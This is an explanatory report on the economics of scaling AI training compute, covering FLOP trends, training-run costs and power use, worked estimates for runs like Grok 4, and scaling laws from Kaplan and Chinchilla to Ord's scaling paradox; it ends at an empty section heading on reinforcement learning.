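# Whether the world can afford to keep scaling AI training compute

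## What brute-force scaling is and what would make it unaffordable

Brute-force scaling means improving artificial intelligence (AI) models mainly by using more computation to train them, while changing the methods comparatively little. Since about 2020, companies have largely built the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. Each generation has required many times more computation than the last, along with more chips, electricity and money. How long this can continue now depends on financing and power supply as much as on computer science.

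### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a computer repeatedly shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. People also use "compute" to mean the chips that do the arithmetic, or their speed, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

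Training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, typically graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model. Reinforcement learning has become central to this stage. In this method, the model attempts a problem, such as one in mathematics, many times, and the training software rewards correct attempts. Much of the computation goes into generating those attempts, which uses a smaller share of a chip's theoretical speed than pre-training does.

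Reinforcement learning started as a small addition to pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that it took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute, for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That share will probably rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for both stages in which the optimal share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. This is an extrapolation to training runs the researchers did not carry out.

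Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It does not count as training compute, but it competes for the same chips. Reasoning models have increased the compute it requires because they write out long intermediate steps before answering. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

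Most of the research half also goes to things other than finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Because the total was ten times the cost of the final runs, it matters whether a quoted price for training a model covers only the final run or all the research that led to it.

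### From GPT-2 to Grok 4

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (a 4 followed by 21 zeros) to train, GPT-3 (2020) about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 (2023) about 2 × 10²⁵. Each used roughly 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out. The GPT-2 figure is uncertain, and Epoch AI's model table lists it as 1.9 × 10²¹, which would make the jump to GPT-3 about 160-fold. The same table lists GPT-4.5 (February 2025) at ten times GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Developers achieved this growth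 by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. The evidence for the most recent part of the trend is thin because data on closed models are scarce after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges.

Before 2020, most researchers were looking for better designs, and the idea that scale alone could advance AI was unfashionable. But scaling worked, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it accounted for about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models. The improvement was also predictable, because researchers had found scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute, and these held smoothly over a long range. According to Forethought, early believers in scaling also saw that a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger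 than any before, and that the potential payoff, up to the replacement of more than half of human labour, would justify the cost.

The term "brute force" comes from computer science, where it describes methods like opening a combination lock by trying every number. Steady progress in AI has likewise required ever larger multiples of compute. The label is a little unfair, because better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of about 3 a year according to an estimate that Forethought cites. But these savings lower the cost of every step of progress by the same proportion, so each step still costs the same multiple of the one before.

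The headlines that declared scaling dead in late 2024 were premature. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 a few months later seemed to confirm them. Developers meanwhile put more compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Part of that gain came from a new method, so not all of it is a return on size.

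### The units

FLOP counts are so large that analysts compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A factor of 100 is two orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it rises by one order of magnitude about every 17 months; if it grows fourfold, that takes about 20 months. People often confuse FLOP, which measures the total amount of computation, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

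Electrical power and energy are also easy to confuse. A gigawatt (GW) measures the power drawn at one moment, which determines whether a grid can connect a site. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy used over time, which determines most of the electricity bill. One gigawatt for a year is 8.76 TWh. OpenAI's data centre capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI equates the 2025 figure to the demand of about 1.5 million average American homes. At full load all year, 1.9 GW of capacity would use 16.6 TWh. A training run that draws 1 GW for 100 days uses 2.4 TWh.

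Spending on AI can be measured as capital expenditure or as amortised cost. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, much of it before they earn anything. Amortised cost is the part of that price that accountants charge to a given period of use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses amortised cost for training, charging each run for its share of the cost of the chips and their equipment.

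A training run can cost far less than the site it runs on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. If the whole site wears out evenly over five years, a year's use costs $7 billion, and a training run that fills the site for 100 days costs about $1.9 billion before electricity. The remaining $33 billion covers the site's other uses over its life. Pricing the run at $35 billion would overstate its cost 18-fold, and adding the $1.9 billion to the $35 billion would count the same chips twice.

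### The argument that scaling is unaffordable

The argument that brute-force scaling would become unaffordable starts with diminishing gains, since each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute behind the last one. Costs multiply as a result, because chips improve more slowly than training runs grow. According to Epoch AI, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, while the compute used in training runs grows fivefold and their cost about 3.5-fold. Electricity is also finite, investors need a return, and ageing societies have other uses for their wealth, with more pensions and care to pay for and fewer workers to pay for them.

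Diminishing gains and multiplying costs show only that scaling gets steeply more expensive. It would become unaffordable if it reached the limit of the electricity supply, investors' patience or society's savings, and any one of these would be enough. A defender of scaling therefore has to show either that costs will stop multiplying or that all three limits are further off than they look.

Diminishing technical gains need not mean diminishing financial returns. A model's error may fall slowly while its revenue rises fast, because customers pay for finished work and a small drop in error can make unusable work usable. Forethought acknowledges this. If revenue grew more than proportionally to the resources spent, each larger training run would be a better investment than the one before, however slowly error fell.

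The present pace of scaling could not last long if the economy grows at its ordinary rate. Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. For a while, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending that starts at 1% of world output and doubles every year passes 60% in six years if output doesn't grow. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

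### Four meanings of "affordable"

People who disagree about whether scaling is affordable often mean different things by the word. They may mean that someone can finance it, that it earns back its cost, that the physical resources exist, or that society accepts what it must give up. A project can meet any one of these conditions and fail to meet another.

Anthropic could finance its scaling in 2025 because investors kept funding it, but it had not yet earned back the cost. As of December, its "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI uses. Such an assessment can quickly become outdated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a year,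 rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. Higher revenue does not necessarily mean profit, though, and the company's compute bill has been growing too.

A project can also be worth its cost and still fail for lack of finance. Forethought describes the bet on scaling as a bet that a well-funded project would reach extremely valuable benefits "before it ran out of money". A project with the same eventual benefits but less money would stop partway, and any lenders would want interest before the benefits arrived.

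Compute can be scarce even when money is plentiful. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's AI capital spending by the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. It also reported that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so in the short run extra money partly bids up the price of existing chips. This kind of shortage may ease once construction catches up. A lasting shortage of electricity would be a more serious failure of the same test.

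Social acceptance is also a separate issue. Suppose a data centre has its loans, customers and grid connection in place, but it pushes up electricity bills in the surrounding towns until the local council refuses permission for the next one, even though the owners can afford to build it. The Apollo Moon landings were the opposite case, with political support but no expected commercial return. The United States Congress paid for them as a national effort, and nobody expected revenue to repay the cost.

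The four tests have to be considered separately, because willing lenders and full order books are not evidence of spare electricity or public consent. For each test, it also matters whether failure would stop spending from growing or make it fall. Suppose that companies hold their annual spending on chips flat. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the same money will buy about seven times as much compute after five years, and a tenfold increase will take a little under six years instead of 17 months. Each year's purchases also add to the chips already installed. For this reason, Epoch AI sees no cause to expect a "wall" when growth slows. A fall in spending would take something harsher, such as lenders refusing to fund replacements for chips that wear out.

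Growth in training compute can slow without any change in budgets. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. A similar slowdown seems to have happened once before. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that the compute used to train the largest models grew more slowly after about 2018, at roughly 4 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the need for large dedicated clusters of chips for runs beyond 10²² FLOP, since earlier runs had used small clusters. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both came after that slowdown.

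## Working out the cost and power use of a training run

A training run's FLOP count is enough for a rough estimate of its price and its electricity use. The calculation goes through chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour:

- chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × hourly price per chip
- energy = chip-hours × power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling

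Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

A training run the size of Grok 4 takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a GPU so common that analysts also use it as a unit of computing power, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 350 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour the run costs $0.7 billion, and at 1.4 kilowatts per chip it uses about 0.5 TWh. Finishing in 100 days requires about 145,000 chips, which together draw 0.2 GW. Taking 200 days would halve the number of chips and the power draw, but the energy use would stay the same and the cost would be roughly unchanged.

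### Where the inputs come from

The peak speed has to match the number format of the run, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic on the H800, a variant with the same peak speed as the H100, and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit arithmetic. Pricing a 16-bit run at the 8-bit speed understates its cost by about a third.

Utilisation is harder to estimate. Training runs typically achieve 30 to 40%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the electricity research institute EPRI wrote with Epoch AI. Utilisation is much lower in reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% in their main text and less in their appendix. If a fifth of the example's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, that fifth would take as many chip-hours as the other four-fifths. The bill would rise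 from $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion, even though the total FLOP would be the same.

Epoch AI assumed an hourly GPU price of $1.90 to $2.20 when it estimated the cost of Grok 4, while Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3.00. The 30% rise in GPU rents during early 2026 would raise a $2.00 price to $2.60 and the cost of the run from $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. If utilisation is 30 to 40% and the price is $1.50 to $3.00, the same run costs between $0.5 billion and $1.4 billion.

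The power estimate starts with the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to account for other equipment in the cluster, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion losses, which gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Chips draw about three-quarters of their maximum on average during training, which lowers the figure to about 1.3 kilowatts. The example uses 1.4 kilowatts, a round figure between this average and the 1.5 kilowatts of capacity that EPRI allows for each H100. The electricity bill depends on average power use, but the grid connection has to be large enough for the peak.

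Epoch AI's own estimates for Grok 4 are all lower than the example's: 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours (0.31 TWh). Most of the difference comes from utilisation. To deliver 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above EPRI's usual range. xAI may have run its chips unusually efficiently or used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. One of the two estimates may also be off, since both rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, which is about as close as careful estimates made with this method can get.

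### What newer chips change

The H100 first shipped in 2022, and large new clusters mostly use its successors. Nvidia's B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 and draws up to 1,000 watts, so it does about 60% more arithmetic per unit of energy. On B200s at the same utilisation, the example run would take about 150 million chip-hours and 0.3 TWh.

The saving in dollars depends on the chip and the buyer. Epoch AI compares chips by their performance per dollar of purchase price, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Nvidia's GB200 scores 1.76 and its GB300 scores 2.33. If hourly prices fell in proportion, the $0.7 billion run would cost about $0.4 billion on the GB200 and $0.3 billion on the GB300. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, which would reduce the cost to $0.12 billion, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Nvidia's price includes a large profit margin, whereas Google designs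 the TPU for its own use and pays little more than the cost of manufacture, so an outside customer would pay more for a TPU than Google does.

These ratios use theoretical speeds and leave out the servers around the chips. They also don't account for rental prices. When chips are scarce, the owner of a faster chip can charge more for it and keep the saving.

The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar is an average over everything the industry bought from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then improved at close to 100% a year as buyers switched to the GB200 and related chips. A cost estimate for a training run a year or two away can therefore be far off, depending on whether a new generation of chips arrives in time.

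### Choices that change the price

The $0.7 billion in the example is an amortised cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, set out how to work out such a cost from the purchase price of the hardware. They assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer hardware improves, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which works out at about 32% of its value annually. The hardware cost of a run is then:

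- amortised cost = value per chip at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The value per chip has to include the equipment around it. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers.

Applying this to the example gives a check on the rental price. An H100 costs $26,000, or about $52,000 with its share of the server and network. Together they lose $1.93 of value an hour. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 12 cents an hour. The total of $2.05 an hour is within Epoch AI's range for rents, although it leaves out the building and the owner's profit.

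The up-front cost is much larger. The 145,000 chips for a 100-day run cost about $7.6 billion with their servers and network, 11 times the amortised cost of the run. EPRI cites a similar $7 billion for the Memphis cluster on which xAI trained Grok 4. The gap was even wider for GPT-4, for which Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware cost of $800 million. The amortised figure is better for judging whether a model earns back its cost, and the up-front figure for judging who could afford to train it. Renting only partly removes the up-front barrier, because low hourly rates usually come with long contracts. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment as their default, and a developer who signs one owes far more than the cost of a 100-day run.

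The cost of the final run also leaves out the research behind it. OpenAI's 2024 split, with about a tenth going to final runs, is not unusual. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Total spending per dollar of final run |
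|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

At these ratios, a $0.7 billion run implies $3 billion to $7 billion of research compute. The true range may be narrower, because Hailuo 02, a video model whose estimated cost is very uncertain, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Without the video models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending measured here, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

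Cottier and colleagues had used a much smaller multiple. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The multiples differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work on a single model, while Denain and Wu counted a company's whole research budget, including models it never released. The smaller multiple is better for estimating what one model cost, and the larger one for estimating what a company must spend to stay at the frontier.

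Staff are the other large omission. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49% of the total when the estimate included their shares in the company, and 19 to 33% when it did not. Including staff and their shares would therefore multiply a compute-only figure by 1.4 to 2. The proportion changed little between GPT-3, which lists 25 contributors, and GPT-4, which lists 284, but Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting it forward from four cases. Compute budgets have grown enormously since those models were developed, and payrolls may not have kept pace.

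### The 2024 estimates and what followed

Cottier and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of how fast costs were rising. They estimated the amortised hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Using cloud rental prices for similar models gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, but costs were about twice as high on average.

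The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single cost estimate. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and they could check very few against a developer's own figures. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. This is a reason to treat the amortised figures as somewhat low, though one check does not establish a bias.

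Energy made up only 2 to 6% of the full development cost of the four models, and about 9% on average of the hardware and energy cost of the final run alone. The worked example gives a similar result, since 0.5 TWh at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $40 million, or 6% of $0.7 billion.

Cottier and colleagues expected from this trend that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Costs have since grown faster, at 3.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's current estimate. Grok 4 cost $490 million, 12 times as much as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, or a little under threefold growth a year. These rates are not exactly comparable with the 2024 figure, because the samples and methods differ and Google's cheap in-house chips lowered that figure, which was about 2.9 without them. But both rates suggest that the $1 billion run was due before 2027. Epoch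 AI has no estimate for a run larger than Grok 4, so nobody outside the companies can say whether it has happened.

Some insiders expected a billion-dollar run sooner. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. OpenAI, at least, spent only about half that on all its final runs of 2024 combined.

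### The cost of a gigawatt

Energy is also a small share of the cost of whole data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, because some of that power never reaches the servers. Much confusion over the price of "a gigawatt" comes from mixing these two measures.

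Other estimates also vary with the hardware. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein puts the cost of a gigawatt at $35 billion, while Nvidia puts it at $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein says Nvidia was probably thinking of later, more expensive generations of its chips.

The electricity for such a site is cheap by comparison. Epoch AI models a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, an average load of 71%, a further 14% for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

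- 1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh a year
- 7.1 TWh × 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour = $0.6 billion a year

The capital cost of $44 billion equals about 75 years of that bill. Bernstein assumes a full load and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which brings the bill to $1.3 billion a year. Even then, its capital cost of $35 billion would cover 27 years of electricity, far longer than any chip will last.

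In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so electricity makes up about 7%. If the price of electricity tripled, the yearly total would rise by about 14%. The lifespan of the equipment affects the total far more. Replacing the equipment after three years raises the annual cost to $13 billion, and keeping it for seven lowers the cost to $7 billion. That $6 billion difference is ten times the annual electricity bill. Expensive power is therefore unlikely to stop a developer who can pay for the chips, as Ostrovsky also argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. These figures don't show whether a site can get the power at all.

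### Four more tenfold steps

The same method can be used to estimate the cost of larger runs if recent trends continue. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing as the year before. The second rate is close to the 1.38 that Cottier and colleagues used and the bottom of Epoch AI's current range. A tenfold increase in compute then takes 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5). By then a dollar buys 1.57 times as much computing, so the larger run costs about 6.4 times as much (10 ÷ 1.57).

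The table starts from the worked example and the release of Grok 4 in July 2025. The energy column assumes that chips become 40% more efficient each year, the rate EPRI gives for leading chips. The power column assumes that every run lasts 100 days. The hardware column uses the multiple of 11 from the worked example.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Date on trend | Cost of the run | Hardware bought new | Energy | Average power |
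|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | mid-2025 | $0.7 billion | $8 billion | 0.5 TWh | 0.2 GW |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | late 2026 | $4 billion | $50 billion | 3 TWh | 1.3 GW |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | mid-2028 | $28 billion | $310 billion | 19 TWh | 8 GW |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | late 2029 | $180 billion | $2 trillion | 115 TWh | 48 GW |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | early 2031 | $1.1 trillion | $13 trillion | 710 TWh | 300 GW |

This is only an extrapolation. It shows what would have to happen for the trend to continue, and the last rows mainly show how soon the trend becomes absurd. Small changes in the rates also compound. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, as it has recently, each tenfold step multiplies the cost by about 5.7 and the last run costs $0.7 trillion. This large saving delays the trillion-dollar run by only a few months.

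The step to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP looks feasible with existing hardware. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, it could deliver 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the company used the whole site for one run. Leading developers can also afford it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $4 billion run would take about a tenth of a year's spending at that rate, which is similar to the share OpenAI usually spends on final runs.

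At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the trend exceeds known construction plans. A 100-day run of that size needs the equivalent of 14.5 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer could cut the requirement to 3.6 million by using 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed and running for 200 days. However, EPRI doubts that 8-bit training would achieve the full doubling in practice. Long runs also carry a risk, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish at the same time with a better model. For this reason, EPRI reports, a run should never last more than 14 or 15 months, and competition pushes the practical limit well below that. The other option is to link several sites together.

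### Published projections for 2030

Published forecasts for 2030 are far below the table. One projection, by Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI, extrapolates from the leading AI supercomputers since 2019. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the projected leading machine of June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. The $200 billion is the price of the whole machine, so the comparable figure in the table is $2 trillion, ten times as much, rather than the $180 billion for late 2029.

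The reason is that supercomputers have grown more slowly than training runs. Each year, their speed has increased 2.5-fold and their cost and power use have doubled, while training compute has grown fivefold. Longer runs explain part of the difference, but they cannot keep getting longer at the old rate. If speed grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, starting from the 200,000 chips of xAI's first Colossus, a 100-day run would then perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In the table, a run of nearly that size occurs in mid-2028, about two years earlier.

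EPRI forecasts power demand by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency and in the length of runs, since a longer run spreads the same energy over more days. On past trends, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3-fold a year. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumes that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33 to 52% and runs lengthen by only 10 to 20%, so power grows 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. It forecasts that the largest run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from about 0.1 GW in early 2025.

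The table's 48 GW for late 2029 is at least three times the top of that range, and two assumptions account for most of the difference. Annual growth of 4.2-fold instead of fivefold, sustained for just over four years, cuts the 48 GW to about 23 GW. If runs also lengthen by 15% a year, to roughly 180 days, the figure drops to about 12 GW. Modest differences in assumed annual growth therefore change the estimated power for the largest run of 2030 from the output of fifty large reactors to that of a dozen.

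EPRI did not model whether utilities could supply even the lower amounts of power, and it considers 10 GW runs of unclear feasibility by 2030, even across several sites. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW.

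## Estimating what each tenfold increase in compute gains

Each tenfold increase in training compute makes a training run cost about six times as much, even with better chips. By the usual formulas, ten times the compute lowers prediction error by 4 to 11%. By one estimate, it also nearly triples the length of the tasks a model can finish. Both measures show diminishing returns, but they support very different views on whether the next tenfold increase is worth its cost.

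### Loss as a power of compute

Researchers usually measure how well training worked by the model's loss, which is its average prediction error. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5% (e⁻³), and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

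Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss changes with scale. They trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute as well as possible between a larger model and more training, loss followed a power law:

- loss = (constant ÷ training compute)^0.050

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. By the same law, a year of fivefold growth in compute lowers the loss by 8%, and the 70-fold jump from one GPT generation to the next lowers it by 19%.

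Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but they knew it eventually had to, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss can't fall to zero. Their laws also contradicted each other at larger scales, where the law for compute gave a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that the two laws crossed at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the top of that range. The exponent of 0.050 is therefore a poor guide to today's largest runs, although people still quote it.

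### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights and fitted a formula that includes a minimum loss. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test its findings:

- L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

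Training compute is about 6 × N × D, since each weight takes part in roughly six operations for every token. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a tenfold increase in compute goes into about 3.16 times as many weights and 3.16 times as many tokens (√10 each). Chinchilla itself had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens:

- before: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937
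- after: 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.865

A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 3.7%, about a third of the reduction Kaplan's law gives. Two more tenfold increases would make the training run slightly larger than Grok 4's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
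| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 | 3.7% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 2.7% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 | 2.0% |

The percentages shrink because the floor makes up a growing share of the total loss. The part above the floor still falls by about 29% with each tenfold increase in compute, so about 100 times the compute would halve it. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.937, because half of that is below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the part above the floor might be the more meaningful measure, because even a small reduction in it could greatly improve quality.

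The last rows of the table go far beyond the experiments behind the formula, in which the largest model had 16 billion weights. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curvature in their results that they didn't model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs that weren't used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones widened. The formula also covers only pre-training. It is good for showing how the gains change as compute grows, but much less reliable for predicting the loss of any particular frontier model.

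Comparing the two laws also shows how much a better method can help. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. The advice was flawed partly because they had used one training schedule for all their runs, which understated what a model could learn from a short run on less data. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data lowers the loss by 2.8%, and a run balanced this way could match Gopher with less than a third of its compute.

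### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, wrote the essay on the scaling paradox that Forethought published. His paradox is that AI has improved impressively while the return on the resources behind it has been very poor. The argument runs as follows:

1. Define a model's accuracy as 1 divided by its loss. On Kaplan's law, accuracy then grows as the 20th root of compute, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. The equivalent powers are about 11 for data and 13 for the number of weights.
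2. Computer scientists seldom consider a problem tractable when its resource needs rise that steeply. The powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3.
3. Better methods make every step cheaper, but they leave the power unchanged.
4. Progress has therefore depended on huge increases in spending, and the room for such increases is finite.

Suppose a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute. Under Kaplan's law, using it with the same amount of compute as before lowers the loss by 5%. A further tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by 11%, the same percentage as without the method.

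The 20th power overstates the problem because it counts the loss floor as part of the model's error. If accuracy is instead defined as 1 divided by the loss above the floor, the Chinchilla constants give a power of about 6.5. That is still steep, and Ord's conclusion that returns diminish still holds, but doubling accuracy then takes about 90 times the compute rather than a million times.

The claim that methods leave the exponent unchanged is based on experience and may not hold in future. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that future training methods should try to raise the exponents. Ord also allows that they could rise, pointing out that people learn to reason without reading the whole internet, so there must be a way of learning that makes much better use of its inputs.

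### Returns to reinforcement learning

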